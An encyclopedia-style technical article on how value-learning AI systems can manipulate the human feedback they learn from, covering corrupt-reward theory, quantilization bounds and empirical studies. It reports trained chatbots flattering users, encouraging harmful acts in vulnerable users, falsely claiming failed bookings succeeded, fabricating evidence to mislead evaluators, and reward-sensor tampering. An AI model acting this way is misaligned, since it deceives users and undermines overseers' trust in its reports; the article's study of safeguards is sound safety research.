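# Safeguards against manipulation of human feedback in value learning

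## How a system that learns values can manipulate its teacher

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people want from their answers, ratings or behaviour, so nobody has to write the goal down in advance. This is useful because many goals are hard to state exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should keep a house clean, which is a hard goal to specify because cleanliness is difficult to measure, though most people know it when they see it. But the system can influence the people it learns from. If it scores well when its user approves, it can raise its score either by doing what she wants or by changing her so that she approves of whatever it does. Proposed safeguards include limits on how hard the system searches for high-scoring outputs, debates in which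 an opposing system attacks a misleading explanation, rules for withholding harmful information, and designs in which influencing the user does not raise the system's score.

Suppose an assistant helps a woman renovate her house and must learn how she weighs cost against safety. It asks whether she would pay 300 dollars a year for a sprinkler contract that lowers the yearly chance of a serious fire from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. She agrees. The contract removes 2 chances in 1,000, so her answer implies that avoiding one fire is worth at least 300 ÷ 0.002 = 150,000 dollars to her. The assistant then offers the same contract at 600 dollars and she declines, which puts the figure between 150,000 and 300,000 dollars. After a few more questions, it can choose wiring and stair rails for her, including in cases she has never thought about. Her answers are feedback, which means any answer, rating,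 approval or correction that the system treats as evidence about her values.

The arithmetic is reliable only if her answers are, and the assistant's framing can change them. If the assistant had put a photograph of a burnt nursery above the question, she might have agreed at 600 dollars, or at 2,000. If it had described the benefit as "a difference of two in a thousand", she might have refused at 300. Neither framing contains a false statement. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a capable system that tries to help a toddler, and points out that the right questions could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. An adult is presumably harder to steer, but a system much more capable than she is may be able to do the same to her.

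### Error, corruption and manipulation

Some wrong answers are harmless. The woman may misread 3 in 1,000 as 3 in 100 and overpay for a smoke alarm. This honest error leaves her as good a source as before, and her next answer may correct it. If her slips go in both directions, they roughly cancel over many questions. Most methods of reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn reward) tolerate such noise.

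Corruption is any event after which a teacher's feedback no longer reflects her values. It can happen by accident. For example, an assistant might show her a picture from a product catalogue to explain what a sprinkler looks like. If the picture happens to frighten her, she may agree to everything for the rest of the evening. Asking again does not help, because all her answers are now biased in the same direction. Everitt and colleagues explain that corrupt reward is a harder problem than noisy reward because the signal may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the truth.

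Manipulation is corruption that the system causes by influencing the user and that its training or planning rewards. If the developer scores the assistant by the number of safety upgrades the user accepts, frightening pictures raise the score, and training will tend to make them more frequent, even if nothing in the system resembles a plan to frighten her. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines manipulation without requiring intent. It counts a system's communication as manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state, or pressured her by attaching a penalty to refusal. The system's objective function determines what counts as a benefit. The benefit condition also separates manipulation from error, which is useful because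 designers can't remove every cause of error but have some control over what benefits the system.

Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition is broad. It may cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and jokes that work by briefly planting a false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about every such case, even those that benefit the person. By the same standard, the picture of the nursery counts as manipulative even if she is later glad of the sprinklers.

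Charlie Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* explains why an assistant probably would not learn to avoid manipulation from the same feedback that teaches it everything else. A learner that assumes people cannot be manipulated, and then thoroughly maximizes what they appear to want, ends up extremely manipulative, because it treats high ratings after a deception as evidence that people like being deceived. Calling an episode manipulation means overruling some of the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, and deciding which ones to overrule is a large part of value learning itself.

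Systems that don't pursue a reward signal can also have a reason to manipulate their teachers. A system that seeks presses of a reward button has a reason to seize the button, a failure that researchers call wireheading. One remedy is to have the system judge the expected outcomes of its plans by its current estimate of what is good, because a plan to seize the button then scores badly. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that if this system has correctly concluded that what is good depends on what humans want, it may still have a reason to make humans want something easier to supply. Their example is a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

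### The routes by which a system reaches its user

An assistant that learns by conversation has at least four ways to affect the person it learns from. The list follows the design of Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which the system asks its user questions in a formal language.

The assistant can manipulate her through its choice of questions and their order. A run of questions about fires can leave her in a different state of mind from a run of questions about her budget. A precise question may also be too technical for her to read unaided, so each one comes with an annotation, a plain-language explanation of what it means. If the annotation misdescribes the question, she may sincerely answer the question as described, and the assistant will record her answer as a response to the formal version.

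The assistant can also influence its teacher through its answers to her questions. She might ask what her life will be like in ten years if she accepts a certain plan. A detailed and accurate reply could contain material that changes her judgment simply because she reads it, such as a persuasive but wrong argument or a description of a temptation that does not exist yet.

Finally, the assistant may act in the world. It can order materials, hire contractors, or arrange things so that the option it favours is the only one left when she decides. Restricting a system to text only partly prevents this. Kenton and colleagues warn that a system that can only talk might persuade the person guarding it to grant access to the internet or to physical equipment.

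### The corrupt reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues put the problem into mathematical form by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for every state. In their corrupt reward version each state $s$ has two rewards. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ measures how good the state really is. The observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number that reaches the system, and a corruption function $C$ connects the two:

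$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In a sound state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true reward. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. Another comes from a boat-racing game, where an agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016 collected points by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In the renovation case, a state includes what the woman has just read and how it has affected her. The observed reward is her approval, and the true reward is how well the result serves her values.

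Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret. A policy is a rule that says what the system does in each situation. Its regret in a given world $\mu$ is the amount by which its expected total true reward over $t$ steps, $G_t(\mu,\pi)$, falls short of what the best policy for that world would collect:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

They then prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

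The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. A state with true reward $r$ in the original has true reward $1-r$ in the mirror, and the mirror's corruption function reverses the flip, so the system observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves identically in both, and if it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in one, it collects $t-G$ in the other. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in one world collects 90 and the worst collects 10, and that no world has a wider gap. A policy that collects 70 has a regret of 20. In the mirror world the same policy collects 30 while the best collects 90, a regret of 60. The two regrets add up to 80 for every policy, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret.

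More data would not help, because the competing explanations predict the same data. The robot may suspect that the reward it sees in the shower is false, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. Likewise, the woman's approval after she sees the picture of the nursery would look the same whether the picture made a vague risk vivid and brought her answers closer to her values or scared her away from them.

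Every safeguard has to add an assumption about where the feedback is reliable. Steiner notes in *New year, new research agenda post* that existing methods already do this. Delegative reinforcement learning hands doubtful decisions to a human supervisor, and works if the supervisor never takes an action that does permanent harm. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers a person's goal from their actions, can handle irrational people if someone first writes down a specific model of their irrationality.

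Everitt and colleagues assume that designers can guarantee that some states are sound, and that at most a fixed number of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of the error instead of the number of corrupt states, but rejected that because their own examples violate such a limit. In their shower example, the observed reward is the maximum and the true reward is close to zero.

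Limiting the number of corrupt states does not protect an ordinary learner. Suppose that at most two of 1,000 risky states are corrupt and that the task is otherwise easy, in that the system can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true reward. A system that maximizes observed reward explores, finds the state that looks best and stays in it. If two states are corrupt, that state could have the lowest true reward of all, 0.001, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The system would then lose 0.999 of a possible 1 in true reward at each step.

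Everitt and colleagues show that a more careful design, which treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward, does no better in the worst case for almost any starting beliefs. After exploring every state, it too rates one state highest, and the same two corruptions can spoil that state. This is partly because a system in standard reinforcement learning learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so observations from other states never contradict an inflated reading.

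### Why rare inputs still matter

These are worst-case results, but the worst case is relevant because of how the system selects states. In the shower and lagoon examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the system prefers. If two states in 1,000 were corrupted at random instead, its favourite would be among them only one time in 500.

Kosoy makes a similar assumption about the user. She supposes that some small fraction of possible inputs, which can be questions, explanations, pictures or events, invalidates the usual view that the user's answers express what the user knows and values. The size of this fraction depends heavily on how the inputs are weighted. Nobody knows what share of all possible texts would unsettle a reader, and human judgment may be dependable only near familiar situations, in which case the share could be large. Kosoy's assumption is easier to believe for inputs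 drawn from a trusted source, such as the questions a careful human interviewer would ask. Such a source is called a base distribution, and the base corruption rate, ε, is the probability that an option drawn from it corrupts the user.

Suppose that ε, the fraction of corrupting questions in the base distribution, is 1 in 10,000, and that the assistant drafts a million questions from that distribution. About 100 of them are corrupting. The assistant gives each draft a proxy score, which is the approval it predicts from the teacher on a scale of 100. The best honest question scores 95. Suppose 90 of the corrupting drafts merely confuse or annoy her and score low, while the other 10 make her willing to approve of anything and score 100. A random pick would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of those 10, but if the assistant picks the draft with the highest score, it is certain to choose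 one of them.

In between, the risk depends on how many drafts the assistant compares. With $n$ independent drafts, the chance that the winner is one of the worst kind is $1-(1-0.00001)^n$, or about 1% for 1,000 drafts, 10% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. If such drafts were ten times rarer, the assistant would run the same risk by comparing ten times as many. The 90 confusing drafts hardly matter, because selection discards them. A maximizer would be safe if no corrupting draft outscored the honest ones, but there is little reason to expect this when the score is the user's own approval.

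Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target. They suggest that typical options avoid both wireheading and manipulation, while the options that score extremely well tend to be outliers that involve one or the other. They compare the trusted options to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very probably fine, but a search for the most extreme apple may turn up the rotten one. In the single-author working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) derives a general version in which stronger optimization shifts weight towards situations with biased feedback whenever those situations tend to score well. In this version, knowing where the bias lies removes the barrier to learning.

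The safeguards use the rarity of corrupting inputs in different ways. Quantilization has the system pick at random from a top fraction of the base distribution, so that corrupting options remain a small share of its choices. In the easy setting above, where 0.1% of states are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues show that such a system's regret is at most about 0.06 per step, while the regret of both maximizers can come close to 1. Debate has an opposing system attack the annotation, and depends on the exchange itself rarely corrupting the person who judges it. Censoring keeps the rare corrupting content out of the answers she receives, even when that content is true. Designs that remove the incentive to manipulate take away the extra score that a corrupting input would earn, so the search no longer favours those rare inputs.

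## Evidence that training on approval produces manipulation

The preceding argument that selecting for approval leads to manipulation is theoretical, but researchers have tested it on language models since 2024. A result fully supports the argument only if it shows both that the outputs pulled people away from their own judgment or values and that training rewarded the system for this. Many studies measure only one of the two.

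*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers nine experiments with 10,101 participants and uses two measures. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model, compared with the change in people who only read information cards. Neither measure shows why a model uses the cues, and a model could score high on efficacy by informing people well.

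Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the behaviour that training on users' ratings rewards. They call this behaviour feedback gaming, in which the system exploits a weakness the feedback already has. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which the system changes a person more deeply and lastingly, for instance by changing her preferences. If the woman renovating her house gives a thumbs-up to any reply that praises her plans, an assistant that learns to praise them all is gaming her feedback. An assistant that makes her a little more afraid of fire each week, so that she approves more upgrades, is tampering with it. Most of the evidence concerns gaming.

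### Training on ratings

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated.

In one setting, users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal gave high ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip. In a third, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned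 to leave out the drawbacks. In the last setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The original model had behaved well almost everywhere outside the third setting, but these behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

The chatbot was rewarded for manipulating users, but these users were simulated, and the researchers had partly scripted their reactions. The researchers concede that the third setting, where the chatbot most clearly changes what a user does before she rates it, is unrealistic. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users react this way.

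*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a reward model to predict human ratings and then training the language model to score well on those predictions. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more money for correct decisions. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

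| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

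The models' correctness barely improved. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

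When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior. Nobody asked for misleading arguments, but the flawed reward encouraged them. The finding applies to people judging under time pressure. The harm was limited to single judgments about facts, and the experiment did not test whether anyone's values changed.

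### Which users the training affects

Most real users presumably don't reward a therapist chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues made only some of their simulated users exploitable. They gave those users background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, which means it could identify these users by other cues.

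Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the system can't easily tell who wants flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied only the share of "validation-seekers", users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who is at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34–36%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3 to 4 points.

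The model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart. Zhang and colleagues show this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two groups from how readily the judge says yes. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses, and let $z$ convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Discrimination $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are then

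$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A lower $c$ means that the model endorses more readily. The original model endorsed 61% of the not-at-fault posters ($H = 0.61$) and 34% of the at-fault ones ($F = 0.34$), so its $d'$ was about 0.69 and its $c$ about 0.07. Based on estimates from one of the two AI judges, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. With the same changes, the original model would endorse about 79% of the not-at-fault posters and 50% of the at-fault ones.

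Asking for honesty hardly helped. Training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11 points when they asked the model to say directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it learned to flatter selectively. It endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than it had before training. So a system trained on approval mainly flatters the users who reward flattery if it can identify them, and otherwise flatters everyone more.

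This experiment changed only the mix of users, so it provides better causal evidence than most. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) objects that earlier evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, was mostly observational and left unclear whether the reward or the training algorithm was responsible. The experiment still relies on simulated users from one source. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar rise, but it also showed a 6-point rise in one run without validation-seekers, so the mix of users can't explain all of the increase.

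### Approval as a signal in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

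In this episode, training seems to have rewarded the model for manipulating real users, though OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause. Approval also misled the people deciding whether to launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI's launch process did not then include an evaluation for sycophancy.

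*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of another chatbot tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up would learn to reward flattery. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

In the largest study of real use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over her moral judgments or personal decisions. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mostly rated the potential for distortion. They found severe potential to distort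 beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Usually, the user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand belief about herself, and Claude did. Less often, Claude invented the claims itself. About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. Users seem to penalize corruption only when they notice it. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They are evidence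 of corruption that people approve of, but it could be accidental, and they don't establish that training on approval produced it.

One of their experiments counts against the simple theory that optimizing for predicted preference always makes manipulation worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies with potential for distortion, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model, which predicts the reply people would prefer, pick the best from increasingly large samples. Choosing from larger samples barely changed the rate of such replies. However, that preference model had also learned to favour honesty and harmlessness, and choosing among 32 replies is weak optimization compared with full reinforcement learning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while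 larger scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

### Mitigations that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. The chatbot remained about as harmful in the therapy setting but scored better on safety benchmarks, so developers relying on those benchmarks would wrongly think it had become safer. The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, because this subtler manipulation was now the best way to earn a high rating.

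Standard tests often missed the problem. Scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks barely changed for many of the harmful chatbots. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that their trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original on one sycophancy benchmark, while endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used this method to detect, almost perfectly, faulty code from a model deliberately trained to produce it. On models that had become misleading through ordinary feedback training, the probe did little better than guessing.

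Rewarding true correctness worked in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues. But a developer can do that only where someone can check the answer independently, and a person's own feedback is usually the only source of information about her values.

### Persuasive ability

Experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggest how far a capable system could move someone if its training did reward manipulation. The researchers instructed AI systems to change people's minds about British policy questions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.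 Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

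This is evidence only of persuasive ability, because the researchers asked for persuasion and no system was trained on the participants' approval. It also suggests that a long, dense annotation would give a system more influence over its user than a short one. Most of the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. A value learner might therefore catch some corrupted answers by asking again much later, provided it had not continued the persuasion in the meantime.

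### How common corrupting outputs are

None of these studies set out to measure the base corruption rate ε, but they give some idea of its size. In everyday use of Claude, severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Claude is a finished product, so this rate reflects feedback training and safety training, and a raw model's rate could be higher or lower. Rates also vary greatly by topic and user. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. They also found higher rates when users showed signs of vulnerability. If the woman asks about her marriage during a crisis, an ε averaged over all users and topics will understate her risk.

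When outputs are hard to judge, misleading ones are common even before any training on approval. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs from models that had not yet trained on feedback, and the original model in the Reddit experiment sided with a third of the posters who were at fault. Many of these cases are ordinary errors, but training on approval pushed them further in one direction. A safeguard that relies on misleading outputs being rare would do little here, unless its designers restrict it to questions that the user can judge well.

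Optimization multiplied the rate of accepted wrong outputs by about 1.5 or 1.6. The change was much larger in the simulated therapy setting, where the chatbot went from almost never encouraging harmful behaviour to routinely encouraging it in exploitable users. When those users are 2% of the population, a chatbot that harms all of them still has an overall harm rate of only 2%, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them.

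## Quantilization of a single choice

A quantilizer picks at random, in proportion to the base distribution, from the top fraction $q$ of options by proxy score. It is a compromise between a maximizer, which always asks the highest-scoring question, and an assistant that draws questions at random from the base distribution. The latter rarely corrupts the user but mostly wastes her time. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), which her institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized before publication in *New paper* (2015).

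The procedure needs a base distribution, a proxy score and a value for $q$. To choose a question, the system does the following:

1. List the questions that the base distribution can produce, with the probability of each.
2. Sort them by proxy score, best first.
3. Go down the list and add up the base probabilities until the total reaches $q$. If a question would carry the total past $q$, count only the part of its probability that fits. Discard everything below that point.
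4. Pick one of the remaining questions at random. The chance of each is its counted probability divided by $q$.

Suppose there are four questions, with base probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% from highest score to lowest, and $q$ is 10%. The top 10% of probability includes all 5 points of the best question and 5 of the next question's 10 points, so the system asks each of them half the time. With $q = 1$, the system imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options that the base distribution can produce. Nobody can list every possible question, but a system can approximate the procedure by drawing 10,000 questions from the base distribution, keeping the best 100 and asking one of those at random.

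Taylor presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. A plain satisficer could reach its target by building a maximizer to do the work. For example, an assistant that only needs a predicted approval of 90 could hire a ruthless salesman to get it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if delegating to a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution.

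### The bound and its proof

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of option $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards an option, counts it in full or counts part of it, so $Q(a)$ is 0, exactly $\gamma(a)/q$, or something in between. In every case

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all options gives

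$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that uses the top tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that uses the top hundredth has at most 100 times. If the cost is 1 for options that corrupt the user and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of corruption. This probability is ε under the base distribution and at most $\varepsilon/q$ under the quantilizer.

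The proof doesn't depend on which options are corrupting or how they score. The bound therefore holds even if every corrupting option has a perfect score, in which case the risk reaches $\varepsilon/q$. The risk is lower when some corrupting options score too low for the quantilizer to keep. In the earlier example, 100 of the million drafts were corrupting, but only 10 of those scored above the honest ones. A quantilizer with $q = 1/100$ keeps 10,000 drafts, 10 of them corrupting, so its risk is 1 in 1,000, compared with a bound of 1 in 100.

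### In what sense a quantilizer is optimal

Suppose the designers trust the base distribution on average but have no idea which options are costly. They might reasonably require that, for every cost function, a policy's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. If a policy chose some option $a$ with a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, it would violate this requirement for a cost function that is positive at $a$ and zero everywhere else. So every acceptable policy satisfies $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every option $a$.

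The quantilizer is the policy with the highest expected proxy score among those that respect this limit. It gives the highest-scoring option its full allowance of probability, then the next highest, and so on until it has assigned all the probability. Any other policy either scores no better or could cause the designers more harm in some case they can't rule out.

The argument depends on their ignorance. Kosoy regards quantilization as proof that a reasonably safe policy exists, and thinks a system might do better if it made good assumptions about its user, such as that she is roughly rational.

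Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee from cost to overall performance. He splits true performance into the explicit reward, which the system can see, and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the base distribution at most $k$ on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true performance}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{explicit reward}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

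Pure imitation loses at most $k$, so quantilizing has the better guarantee only if it raises the explicit reward by more than $k/q - k$. Suppose questions score 60 on average, the top hundredth score 90, and $q = 1/100$. If the average hidden loss is at most 0.1 points, quantilizing gains 30 points and risks losing up to an additional 9.9, so it has the better guarantee. If the hidden loss may be as much as 1 point, quantilizing risks losing up to an additional 99 points for the same gain, and imitation is safer.

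Carey also shows that a policy has no guarantee if it ever chooses an option that the base distribution never produces. This is a problem for the common approach of maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour, which often settles on a single option. When the options form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the chosen option could cause unlimited hidden harm.

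### Choosing a question

In the renovation example, suppose 1 in 100 questions from the base distribution would teach the assistant something useful about the woman's values, and 1 in a million would corrupt her. With $q = 1/100$, the risk of corruption is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 questions were corrupting, the upper bound would be 1 in 10.

The table shows both cases for several values of $q$ under the worst ranking, in which every corrupting question outscores every useful one and every useful question outscores the rest.

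| $q$ | Useful, if 1 in a million corrupt | Corrupting, if 1 in a million corrupt | Useful, if 1 in 1,000 corrupt | Corrupting, if 1 in 1,000 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 0.001% | 10% | 1% |
| 1/100 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering $q$ helps until it reaches the share of useful questions. By then the assistant already asks useful questions almost every time, so lowering $q$ further only adds risk. The maximizer always asks a corrupting question if the base distribution can produce one, even rarely.

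The proposal to use quantilization in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning rests on a condition about these shares. Kosoy assumes that producing a useful question takes much less optimization than producing a malicious one. Let $u$ be the share of useful questions in the base distribution and $r$ the highest risk that the designers will accept for one question. They need $q \ge \varepsilon/r$ to keep the risk down and $q \le u$ to make nearly every question useful. Both are possible only if

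$$\frac{\varepsilon}{r} \le q \le u, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad \varepsilon \le r\,u.$$

If the designers accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 questions are useful, then ε can be at most 1 in 100,000. When one question in a million is corrupting, any $q$ between 1/1,000 and 1/100 works. When one in 1,000 is corrupting, no $q$ works, because ε is 100 times too large.

Optimization can also be measured in bits, where each bit halves the share of options that remain. Finding a useful question takes about 6.6 bits in both cases, while finding a corrupting one takes about 20 bits in the safe case and 10 in the dangerous case. The condition requires a gap between these two amounts, which shrinks from about 13 bits in the safe case to about 3 in the dangerous one.

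The table also shows a limit of the method. At $q = 1$, the assistant needs about 100 questions to get one useful answer, with a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 in the safe case. At $q = 1/100$, it gets a useful answer from a single question at the same risk. So under the worst ranking, quantilization saves the woman from reading 99 dull questions but doesn't make a useful answer any safer. For each useful answer, quantilization is safer than maximization, but it is safer than imitation only if some corrupting questions score badly.

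### The regret bound for quantilising agents

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to their corrupt reward model, in which the system observes a false reward in some states. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks uniformly at random from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there. This differs slightly from Taylor's procedure in that the designers fix the threshold, which determines the fraction.

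Suppose that at most $m$ of $N$ states are corrupt. In the worst case, all of them pass the threshold and have a true reward of 0, while the sound states that pass have a true reward of exactly $\delta$. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least $(1-\delta)N$ states pass. The agent's regret per step, measured against a best possible reward of 1, is then at most

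$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward of the sound states, but it also leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best balance is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{m/N}$, which gives

$$\text{regret per step} \;\le\; 1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.968 and at least 32 states meet it. The agent picks the corrupt state at most about 3% of the time, which gives the regret bound of about 0.06 mentioned earlier. With ten corrupt states in 1,000, the bound rises to 0.19.

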